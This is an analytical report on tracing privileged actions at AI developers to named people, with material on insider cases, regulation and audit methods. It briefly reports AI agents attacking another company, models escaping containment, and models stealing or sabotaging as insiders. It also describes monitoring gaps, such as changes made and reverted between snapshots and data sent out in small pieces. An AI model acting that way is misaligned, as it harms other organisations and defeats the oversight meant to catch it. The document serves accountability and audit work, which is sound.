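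A real company will rarely know these percentages, but it can still match its response to the strength of the evidence. An 82% probability is more than enough to ask Osei for an explanation, and probably enough to suspend his access to the weights while he gives one. It is too low for dismissal, because a company that dismissed 50 people on such evidence would wrongly dismiss about nine of them.

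### Linwei Ding's badge

A helper supplied false evidence in the case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who took files about Google's AI supercomputers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google recorded its employees' badge scans, two-factor logins and the internet addresses they logged in from. If an employee's account logged in from one place while their badge opened a door in another, the system produced an "Impossible Location Signal" and notified the security team.

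On 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, someone scanned Ding's badge at his office building in the United States while Ding was in China. Google's investigators reviewed camera footage at the end of the month and saw another employee scanning the badge. That employee, whom Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* describes as an intern, told Google that Ding had asked for the scans so that he would appear to be at work.

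The badge record was accurate, but it showed only where Ding's badge was. If Google had found a suspicious login from China on 6 December, Ding could have used the scan as an alibi and suggested that somebody had stolen his password. A helper can therefore make a guilty person look innocent, as well as incriminate an innocent one. The footage was better evidence because it showed who scanned the badge.

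Google also accepted Ding's explanation too early. On 2 December it detected some uploads to his personal account, and six days later he told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention more than 1,000 other confidential files he had uploaded between May 2022 and May 2023. To avoid immediate detection, he had copied their contents into a notes application and turned the notes into PDFs. Google found these uploads in his network history on about 29 December, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup. That history was already available when the investigator first spoke to him, and searching it then would have revealed the other uploads. The same search would help an honest employee by showing that he had made no others.

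### The recording device at OpenAI

Records of what a person asked an AI tool can also become evidence. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, and the company dismissed him. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is set for 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). A judge has since released him on a $1 million bond (The National, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*). The evidence against him is still only allegations, which no jury has heard. The charge does not concern a privileged action, and OpenAI has said it has no indication that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

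On 30 September, OpenAI's staff found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. The company estimated that it was installed around 28 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The room had no camera at the time, so prosecutors had to rely on less direct evidence. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that other cameras showed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it.

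The complaint also alleges that he used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, their calendars and where executives met, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. A further court filing alleges that Alfozan used an AI tool for OpenAI employees to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and learn who was likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

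How much such queries prove depends on what other employees ask. If hundreds of people use the tool every month to find a meeting room, a question about a room's capacity proves almost nothing. Questions about Saudi ministers are presumably rarer. But Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which retells Financial Times reporting, describes Alfozan as OpenAI's only Saudi employee and the host of a round table that a Saudi minister attended. He could have had an innocent interest in those meetings, and a defence lawyer would want to see the queries of colleagues who dealt with other countries.

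In a second set of queries, between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's spouse to ask about building, hiding and remotely accessing a continuous audio recorder. Prosecutors offer this as evidence against Alfozan, but the account alone doesn't show who was typing. To establish that, they would need other evidence, such as a record of which device sent the prompts and who had it.

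Other evidence would identify him much more directly if it is proved at trial. After the discovery, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and it allegedly recorded him looking behind the television on 5 October. Prosecutors later said his personal laptop contained more than 160 hours of recordings. A device installed on 28 September could not have recorded that much by 30 September, so if the figure is right, the recording must have begun earlier or involved more than one device.

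According to Antena 3, his lawyers have portrayed him as a tinkerer with no motive worse than excessive curiosity, and argue that the government has produced no evidence that he acted for Saudi intelligence. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. Much of the argument is therefore about his intent, and the records of his queries and movements are only indirect evidence of it.

### What the person knew at the time

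In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Both sets of counts concerned the same seven categories of secrets, but for espionage the prosecution also had to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government.

Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions on 20 August. The evidence that Ding meant to help China came mostly from the autumn of 2023, months after he had finished the uploads. At an earlier hearing, reported by Courthouse News, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. In the order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria also wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

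The theft convictions stand. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to a day less than 12 months in prison and said of the thefts, "He knew very well what he was doing." Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

A company can apply the same approach to Osei. If he switched off a filter on Friday and wrote on Monday that the filter was a nuisance anyway, the message is weak evidence of what he wanted on Friday. A warning the tool showed him just before he confirmed the change is much stronger evidence, as is a handover briefing he accepted an hour earlier. These records could also excuse him, for example if the screen described the public filter as a test copy.

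### Responsibility without control

An operator may know what an automated system is doing and still be unable to prevent harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people then blame the human nearest the accident, who had only limited control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light indicated only that a valve had received the command to close, and the operators reasonably took it to mean that the valve had closed.

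Percy and d’Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a more recent example. A company runs several therapy chatbots and has one human therapist take over whenever a chatbot's output matches a list of warning signs. The therapist has little influence over the conversations but gets the blame when one goes wrong. Percy and d’Avila Garcez argue that human oversight works only if the human can intervene meaningfully. They also doubt that people are suited to finding occasional errors in fluent text, which they compare to looking for discoloured pixels in a photo.

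#### Six hundred calls under one name

The number of actions alone often shows whether an operator had any real control. Suppose Osei supervises 12 agents during an eight-hour shift, and each makes 50 privileged calls, such as changing a permission or restarting a server. The log then contains 600 calls under his name. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take five of the eight hours.

If Osei's other duties leave him only one hour for the 600 calls, he can give each call six seconds, or review 120 properly and let the other 480 through. In the second case, a harmful call has a four in five chance of going through unread, even if he judges every call he reads correctly. An investigator who looks only at the harmful call will see that Osei approved something he should have refused, but not that he lacked the time to review all 600 properly.

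A high approval rate does not by itself show that the named person was careless, because a careful reviewer might approve 594 out of 600 requests if the agents are good. But SonarSource's survey of developers gives a company reason to suspect that some approvals are automatic.

The company can find out by occasionally adding harmless test requests that a reviewer ought to refuse. Suppose that over several months Osei refuses 20% of them, while colleagues with the same workload refuse 80%. The problem is probably Osei. If everyone refuses 20%, the company has given its staff a job people can't do, and replacing Osei would only put someone else in the same position. The tests would have to be rare and varied, or reviewers might learn to recognise them.

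The company could also ask Osei to approve only the calls that could do lasting harm. If 40 of the 600 calls could, reviewing them takes 20 minutes, and he can fairly answer for those 40 decisions. For the other 560, he can answer for the instructions he gave the agents and any alerts he ignored, but not for failing to read each call.

### The other people who contributed

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Thompson would judge each person on their own contribution, rather than blame only the person at the top or the whole organisation. He would excuse people to the extent that they acted under compulsion or could not reasonably have known what would happen.

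Applied to an AI developer, this means asking the same questions about several people. Suppose one of Osei's 12 agents deletes the only copy of some safety-test results. An investigation might find the following:

| Person | Contribution | What the person knew | What the person could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osei | Approved the deletion after four seconds | A warning was on his screen | Refused, though he had 600 calls to deal with |
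| Brandt | Gave the agents permission to delete files | The folder had no backup | Excluded that folder |
| Hall | Raised the limit from four agents per person to 12 | Osei had written that he could not keep up | Kept the limit at four, or added staff |
| Reyes | Designed the approval screen without file names | Unclear until someone asks | Displayed the names |

An ordinary log of actions would connect only one of the four, Osei, to the deletion. This is the basis of a serious objection to identifying operators at all, that it protects managers and designers. The company can name someone within an hour, dismiss that person and leave the limit at 12. In the Kiro outage, too, the engineer was the easiest person to name.

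The log can also record who set the permissions, staffing and deadlines. Percy and d'Avila Garcez make a similar argument about the companies that build and use AI. They think it is inadequate to hold only a product's team accountable, and want each layer of the supply chain to answer for its own contribution. The same principle could apply to people within a single AI company.

This reply works well for decisions about permissions, because Brandt has to change a setting and the system can record her name when she does. It works less well for staffing and deadlines, because Hall can halve a team without touching the system that the agents run on, and a deadline may exist only in a conversation. Managers also help decide what the company logs, and may see no need to log their own decisions.

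A developer can close some of this gap by recording for each shift the number of agents per operator, the number of calls, and the name of whoever set the limit. It can also let Osei attach an objection at the start of a shift, such as "I can't review this many". Hall would then have to respond or explain later why he didn't. These measures would not reveal an unspoken threat that people who object do not get promoted.

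Recording more names could also lead the people named to blame one another. To avoid that, the company should judge each person's contribution separately instead of dividing a fixed amount of blame among four people. If Osei read the warning and approved the deletion because he didn't care about the results, it is no excuse that Hall had tripled his workload. If Osei never had time to read the warning, Hall has more to explain than he does.

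### What an accused operator needs

Osei cannot answer properly if he has seen only the entry with his name on it. He needs the full log for the period, including the password vault's records, the server's own list of logins and any known faults in the logging software. He may also need to know how colleagues use the same tool, to show that his behaviour was normal. If the company fears that this would reveal its defences or other people's private information, it can have him read the material under supervision or let an independent expert read it on his behalf, but it should not choose the relevant entries for him.

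Courts face the same problem. Constantin reports that at a hearing in November, the judge in Alfozan's case worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should. Prosecutors are also contesting the defence's plan to review evidence with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A company might have good reason to keep confidential logs away from an outside AI service. But nobody can read a million entries without software, so if Osei may not use his own, the company should provide some on a computer it controls.

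He also needs a real chance to contest the log before the company decides. The person who hears him should not be his accuser, the log's administrator or the manager who set his workload. If the case rests on an analysis by an AI model, he should be able to have someone else repeat it. OpenAI said that it had used its own models to work out where the recorder came from and that a specific employee had planted it. Such a conclusion is a useful lead, but Osei cannot question a model about its reasons as he could a witness, so the company has to produce the records behind it.

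Finally, nobody should presume that the log is right. For most of the period in which the Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters over Horizon's figures, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, which the accused had little chance of finding. An AI developer should require whoever controls the log to show, before anyone relies on an entry, that the logging system was working when it recorded the entry, that the entry still matches the hash deposited outside the company, and that an independent record supports it.

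If the company should have kept a record and did not, it should not hold the gap against Osei. Suppose the vault's records for that Tuesday have disappeared. They might have shown that Brandt had checked out the account, and without them Osei cannot prove it. The company should hold the gap against Osei only if there is separate evidence that he deleted the records himself. He should be able to contest that evidence in the same way.

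## Checking a frontier AI developer's arrangements

Osei can contest a log entry only if the company kept good records, and he cannot check that on his own. Regulators and outside assessors are better placed to check. They need to know what the law requires of the developer and what it has promised, and then they can test whether it keeps those promises.

### What the law requires

No rule in this table requires a frontier developer to record which person took a privileged action, but each touches on the subject:

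| Rule | Nearest requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Logs of remote biometric identification must identify the people who verified the results | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and users of high-risk AI systems must keep logs for at least six months, and users must assign human oversight to competent people | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
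| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign it must protect against insider threats | Already applies |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including from internal use of their models | Already applies |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same as SB 53 | 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An outside auditor must check that the developer follows its plan | January 2028 |

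Only artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* mentions people's identities in a log. It requires every high-risk system to be able to log events automatically, but the log has to identify people only when the system is used for remote biometric identification. For example, if such a system compares faces in a railway station with a list of wanted people and finds a match, the log has to identify the officer who checked the match, but not an engineer who had loosened the matching rules.

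An amending regulation postponed the EU's rules on high-risk AI systems to these dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The duty to assign oversight is a useful model even where it does not apply. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would name the reviewer and state what they may decide, when they should intervene and whom they alert. It would also include a record of what happened when the system misbehaved.

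DATUREX's *Art. 19 AI Act* gives a six-month minimum for how long providers must keep logs, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for users. Six months would be too short for thefts like Linwei Ding's, because the most recent of his earlier uploads was about seven months old when Google found it. The law does require a longer period where the system's purpose calls for one.

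An engineer who edits a chatbot's prompt or copies its weights is not ordinarily using a high-risk system. The developer instead comes under the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which has applied since August 2025 and which the Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) say it is less clear whether the chapter covers models that a company uses only internally, but they argue that the Code of Practice fills some of the gap. The code requires signatories to protect against insiders, including models that steal or sabotage, and to describe all their security measures to the EU's AI Office. The provisions they quote let the company choose its method. But a company can hardly protect itself against insiders it cannot identify, so the AI Office would have good reason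 to ask how it traces actions to the people behind them. Following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains.

The American laws set no minimum standard for a developer's plan. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* adds that developers file their reports on internal use privately with California's Office of Emergency Services, where one adviser reviews them. An earlier version of the bill would have made the reports public, but companies opposed it. The Illinois auditors will check whether a company follows its plan, but not whether the plan is adequate.

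SB 53 still requires a developer to follow the plan it publishes, so a developer that promised to record the person behind every privileged action would have to do it. The same rule gives companies a reason to promise little, since a vague plan is easier to follow.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its plan under SB 53, so its exact wording matters. The framework's examples of access controls for unreleased weights include multi-factor login, detailed logging and approval by several people. A separate entry covers software that lets staff work with the weights indirectly. OpenAI limits this access to authorised people and reviews it regularly, but the granting of access only "may be monitored and logged", so an auditor could not fault the company for leaving a grant out of the log. OpenAI also promises to screen staff and monitor for unusual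 activity. The framework does not specify whether the logs identify people or only accounts, or how long OpenAI keeps them.

In a February 2026 risk report quoted by Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders required security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". The passage they quote from Google DeepMind's safety framework concerns important internal uses in which a model might undermine human control, so it covers the model's behaviour rather than the staff's.

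Readers cannot rank the three companies from these passages, because the passages address different threats and each company may disclose more elsewhere. Delaney and colleagues write that some of their recommendations go beyond current industry practice, particularly on insider threats, which suggests that detailed disclosure is rare. Companies have a decent reason to withhold some details from the public, since describing the controls would help anyone trying to bypass them.

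Developers disclose more about how they monitor their models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains how the company contains models during training and monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, employees can give these models access to the wider internet, Slack and internal code, and OpenAI then relies more on the model's training and on live monitoring to prevent leaks.

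Such monitoring might catch an agent that copied the weights, but if Osei copied them by hand, there would be no model to watch. Even an alert about an agent may be traceable only to a job, not to the researcher who started it. OpenAI could easily link the job's Control Room ID to that researcher's account, and may well do so, but Raj does not mention such a link.

The difference also appears in OpenAI's August announcement. Help Net Security reported that the company's monitors inspected every token, or small piece of text, that a model produced. At the time, OpenAI was still improving its ability to collect and monitor security logs, which are more likely to show what an employee did.

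### Complaints about access at OpenAI

Some OpenAI staff had raised concerns about its security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a November 2026 Reuters report published by NDTV. Its sources, five people familiar with the matter, said OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, so anyone with access to the code could read details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub. Conversations with leaders and the board left some staff believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

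OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its main repository contains only part of its code and not the model weights. The complaints and the reply can both be true, because a company can protect its weights well and still let too many people read its code. Neither shows whether OpenAI could tell from its logs who read which files.

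In July, three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security company, used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. They reached some internal systems, including the main repository. If they used the employees' identities there too, the logs would have recorded the researchers' actions under those employees' names. The researchers reported what they had done, but a thief would not have, and OpenAI would have had to work out for itself who was responsible.

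A log would also miss some of the people who could have prevented an incident. Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about weak security months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. OpenAI now says it acts promptly on reported problems. System logs would not contain those emails, so an assessor should also request written warnings and the replies to them.

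### What a regulator could ask for

Delaney and colleagues propose a single format for the reports on internal use that developers owe regulators in California, New York and the EU. For insider threats, the developer would argue that its staff lack the means, the motive or the opportunity to do catastrophic harm, and support the argument with evidence. On opportunity, the evidence would include:

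- who may send prompts to internal models, retrain them or handle their weights, including the weights of retired models;
- roughly how many employees and contractors have each kind of access;
- how many people can use helpful-only models;
- whether the company logs every interaction and searches the logs for unusual patterns;
- how it requires several people to authorise sensitive operations;
- what happened when testers played the part of a malicious insider, perhaps with a foreign government's help.

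The headcounts are a good test of whether a developer has a complete list of who may do what, because a developer with such a list could count its privileged users. The NSA could not establish how many privileged users it had before its reforms.

Delaney and colleagues would put all of this in a confidential annex. They would also have developers present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain any evidence they leave out. For attribution, a developer would have to describe the most likely way someone could act without being identified.

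Their list does not cover whether a logged interaction can be traced to one person. A company where five engineers share an account could truthfully report that it logs everything. A regulator could fix this by also asking what share of the last quarter's privileged actions the company can trace to a person, and how it calculated that share.

Another gap in the format is that Delaney and colleagues treat a system prompt update as a minor change that does not by itself require a new report, though the next quarterly report may mention it. This is sensible for internal systems, whose prompts may change every day. But a regulator who applied the same rule to public models would have received no immediate report of the edits to Grok's system prompt.

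### Assessors inside the company

A regulator who reads a report still depends on the company's description of itself. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators access to a developer's systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work. The evaluators would usually work in the developer's offices, as inspectors do in nuclear power and banking.

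There have been two early trials. In March 2026, an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's agent monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, a research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or access the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

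Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment of at least three subjects: agent monitoring, the permissions and security controls on agents, and model alignment (whether models behave as intended). These do not include identifying human operators, although an assessor who examines an agent's permissions could also ask who granted them. They list the security of model weights among later extensions.

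They also set terms to protect the evaluators' independence. The company would have to give a specific reason for refusing any request. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter, and the company could remove sensitive information but not unwelcome findings. A named senior employee would answer for the company's response, and serious problems would go to the board. The last two terms give the findings a forum in Bovens's sense, though the board is part of the company being examined.

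#### The dispute over OpenAI's assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Critics found the terms much narrower than the promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

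OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and can ask the company to confirm what they learn informally.

The blogger thezvi calls the partners credible and welcomes the programme in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. The post sets out Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

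These terms would matter a lot to an assessor checking attribution. Suppose Osei wants to tell her that his whole team uses Brandt's login at weekends. If he is not on the approved list, the company learns of the conversation before it happens, and he may decide not to talk to her. If he does tell her, she cannot publish it on his word alone. She could still establish it independently, for example by finding that Brandt's account was used on a Saturday when Brandt was on a plane.

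Her lack of Slack access is also a loss, because engineers may agree on a handover or ask to borrow a login in a chat message. Unlimited access would expose many private conversations unrelated to safety. As a compromise, the developer could let her read the messages sent around the time of each action she is examining.

### Tracing a sample of actions

Suppose the developer logged a million privileged actions last year, most of them by agents. An assessor cannot check them all, but she can trace a random sample:

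1. She confirms that the log matches the hashes deposited outside the company.
2. She picks 300 entries, using random numbers that the company cannot predict.
3. She follows each entry from the account to the session and from the session to a person. This may take her through the password vault, a handover record or an agent's task ID.
4. She compares the result with something outside the log, such as the duty rota or a signature from the person's hardware key.
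5. She counts a failure if the trail stops at a shared account, a team or an agent.

She has to decide what counts as a failure before she starts. Otherwise the company may persuade her that "somebody on the safety team" identifies the operator precisely enough, much as the NSA reported unfinished measures as complete.

If 1% of all entries were untraceable, the chance of drawing 300 without hitting one would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 4.9%. So if she traces all 300, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. In a log of a million actions, that still leaves room for 10,000 that nobody could trace. Tighter limits need much larger samples:

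| Entries traced without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence | Untraceable actions this allows in a million | Time at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 50,000 | 20 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 100 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 998 hours |

One failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. She should also find out why it happened, since a forgotten shared account could have caused the same failure in thousands of other entries.

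A random sample is a poor way to check rare actions. If people copied model weights 40 times in the year, the chance that the sample of 300 includes any of those copies is about 1.2%. She should trace all 40, which would take about 13 hours.

### Staging actions

Sampling the log cannot reveal actions that were never recorded. The assessor tests for such gaps by having people take harmless privileged actions and checking whether each one appears in the log. For example, Brandt might switch off a filter on a test model that has no users, or copy a dummy file as large as the real weights.

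If the system failed to record 5% of actions, the chance that it would record all 59 staged actions is 0.95 to the power of 59, or 4.8%. With 58 actions the chance is 5.1%, so she needs at least 59 to rule out a 5% gap with 95% confidence. She could easily miss a smaller gap. If the system failed to record 1% of actions, all 59 would still appear in the log more than half the time.

The calculation assumes that the staged actions resemble the real ones. Fifty-nine edits through the same web console would not test whether the developer can identify someone who logs in directly as root. The assessor therefore needs to spread the staged actions over every route she can find, including scripts, maintenance accounts and agents, and over nights and weekends. If one route matters most, such as direct access to the weights server, she needs 59 actions on that route alone to establish the same limit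 for it.

The people who run the log should not know when the staged actions will happen, or they may watch more closely than usual. Someone senior outside that team has to know, so that the company doesn't shut down a real training run in response to a staged theft.

Staged actions also help the assessor find wrong names, which tracing often misses. If Brandt borrows Osei's key and laptop, the log will lead to Osei, and the assessor may count that as a success. When she stages the action, she knows who took it. She can arrange 20 actions, some with borrowed keys or unlocked screens, and ask the company's investigators to name the person behind each. "We can't tell" should count as a better answer than a confident mistake. Even 20 correct names out of 20 would be consistent with an error rate of nearly 14%, but a few wrong names would be a clear warning against disciplining anyone based on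 the log alone.

### Comparing the system with the log

The assessor can also look for unrecorded changes among real actions. She has a program copy the settings of every prompt, filter and agent once an hour for a month, then lists every difference between consecutive copies. If the log accounts for 497 of 500 differences, the other three need an explanation. One might be an automatic update, and another might be an engineer's edit through a forgotten maintenance account.

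This method misses anything that somebody changes and restores between two copies. If Osei switched a filter off at 18:04 and back on at 18:50, the copies taken at 18:00 and 19:00 would be identical. Taking copies at random times would make such changes harder to hide, and taking them more often would catch more of them.

It also misses copying, because copying the weights does not change them. To detect copying, the assessor can compare the log with the network's separate record of how much data left the server. A transfer as large as the weights with no matching log entry would be alarming. A thief who sent the weights out in small pieces over several weeks would be harder to detect.

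### Reconstructing a handover and an emergency

The assessor can choose one handover and one use of emergency access and ask the company to reconstruct each from its records. This shows whether the records fit together, which tests of single entries don't. She should choose the events herself, preferably from a night or a weekend, because the company would naturally offer its tidiest examples.

To check the handover, the assessor asks who controlled the run at each minute, which alerts were open, what the outgoing operator wrote about them, and when the incoming operator accepted control. She then looks for commands the outgoing operator issued after that time, and for alerts that still went to that operator's phone.

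For the emergency, she asks who used the access, what they did with it, who received the alarm and how soon that person responded. She checks that the password was changed afterwards and that the reviewer was not the person who had used it. She can also ask who had the authority to stop the system that night, since Carlucci and colleagues found no named person for several such decisions in public documents. If the company gives her a name, she can phone that person on a Sunday morning to check that they can be reached outside working hours.

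Reconstructing one handover and one emergency shows how long the company takes to establish who was in control, though one of each is far too few to estimate how often either goes wrong. If the company needs three weeks to do this for a quiet night, it is unlikely to manage within hours when an agent is attacking another company.

Finally, she should pick a few incidents from the past year in which the company identified an operator, and ask who questioned that person, what explanation they gave and what happened next. She can also ask whether anyone questioned the manager who had set the workload or waived the second approval. If the file contains a name and a dismissal letter but no explanation from the person dismissed, the company has identified someone without holding them to account.
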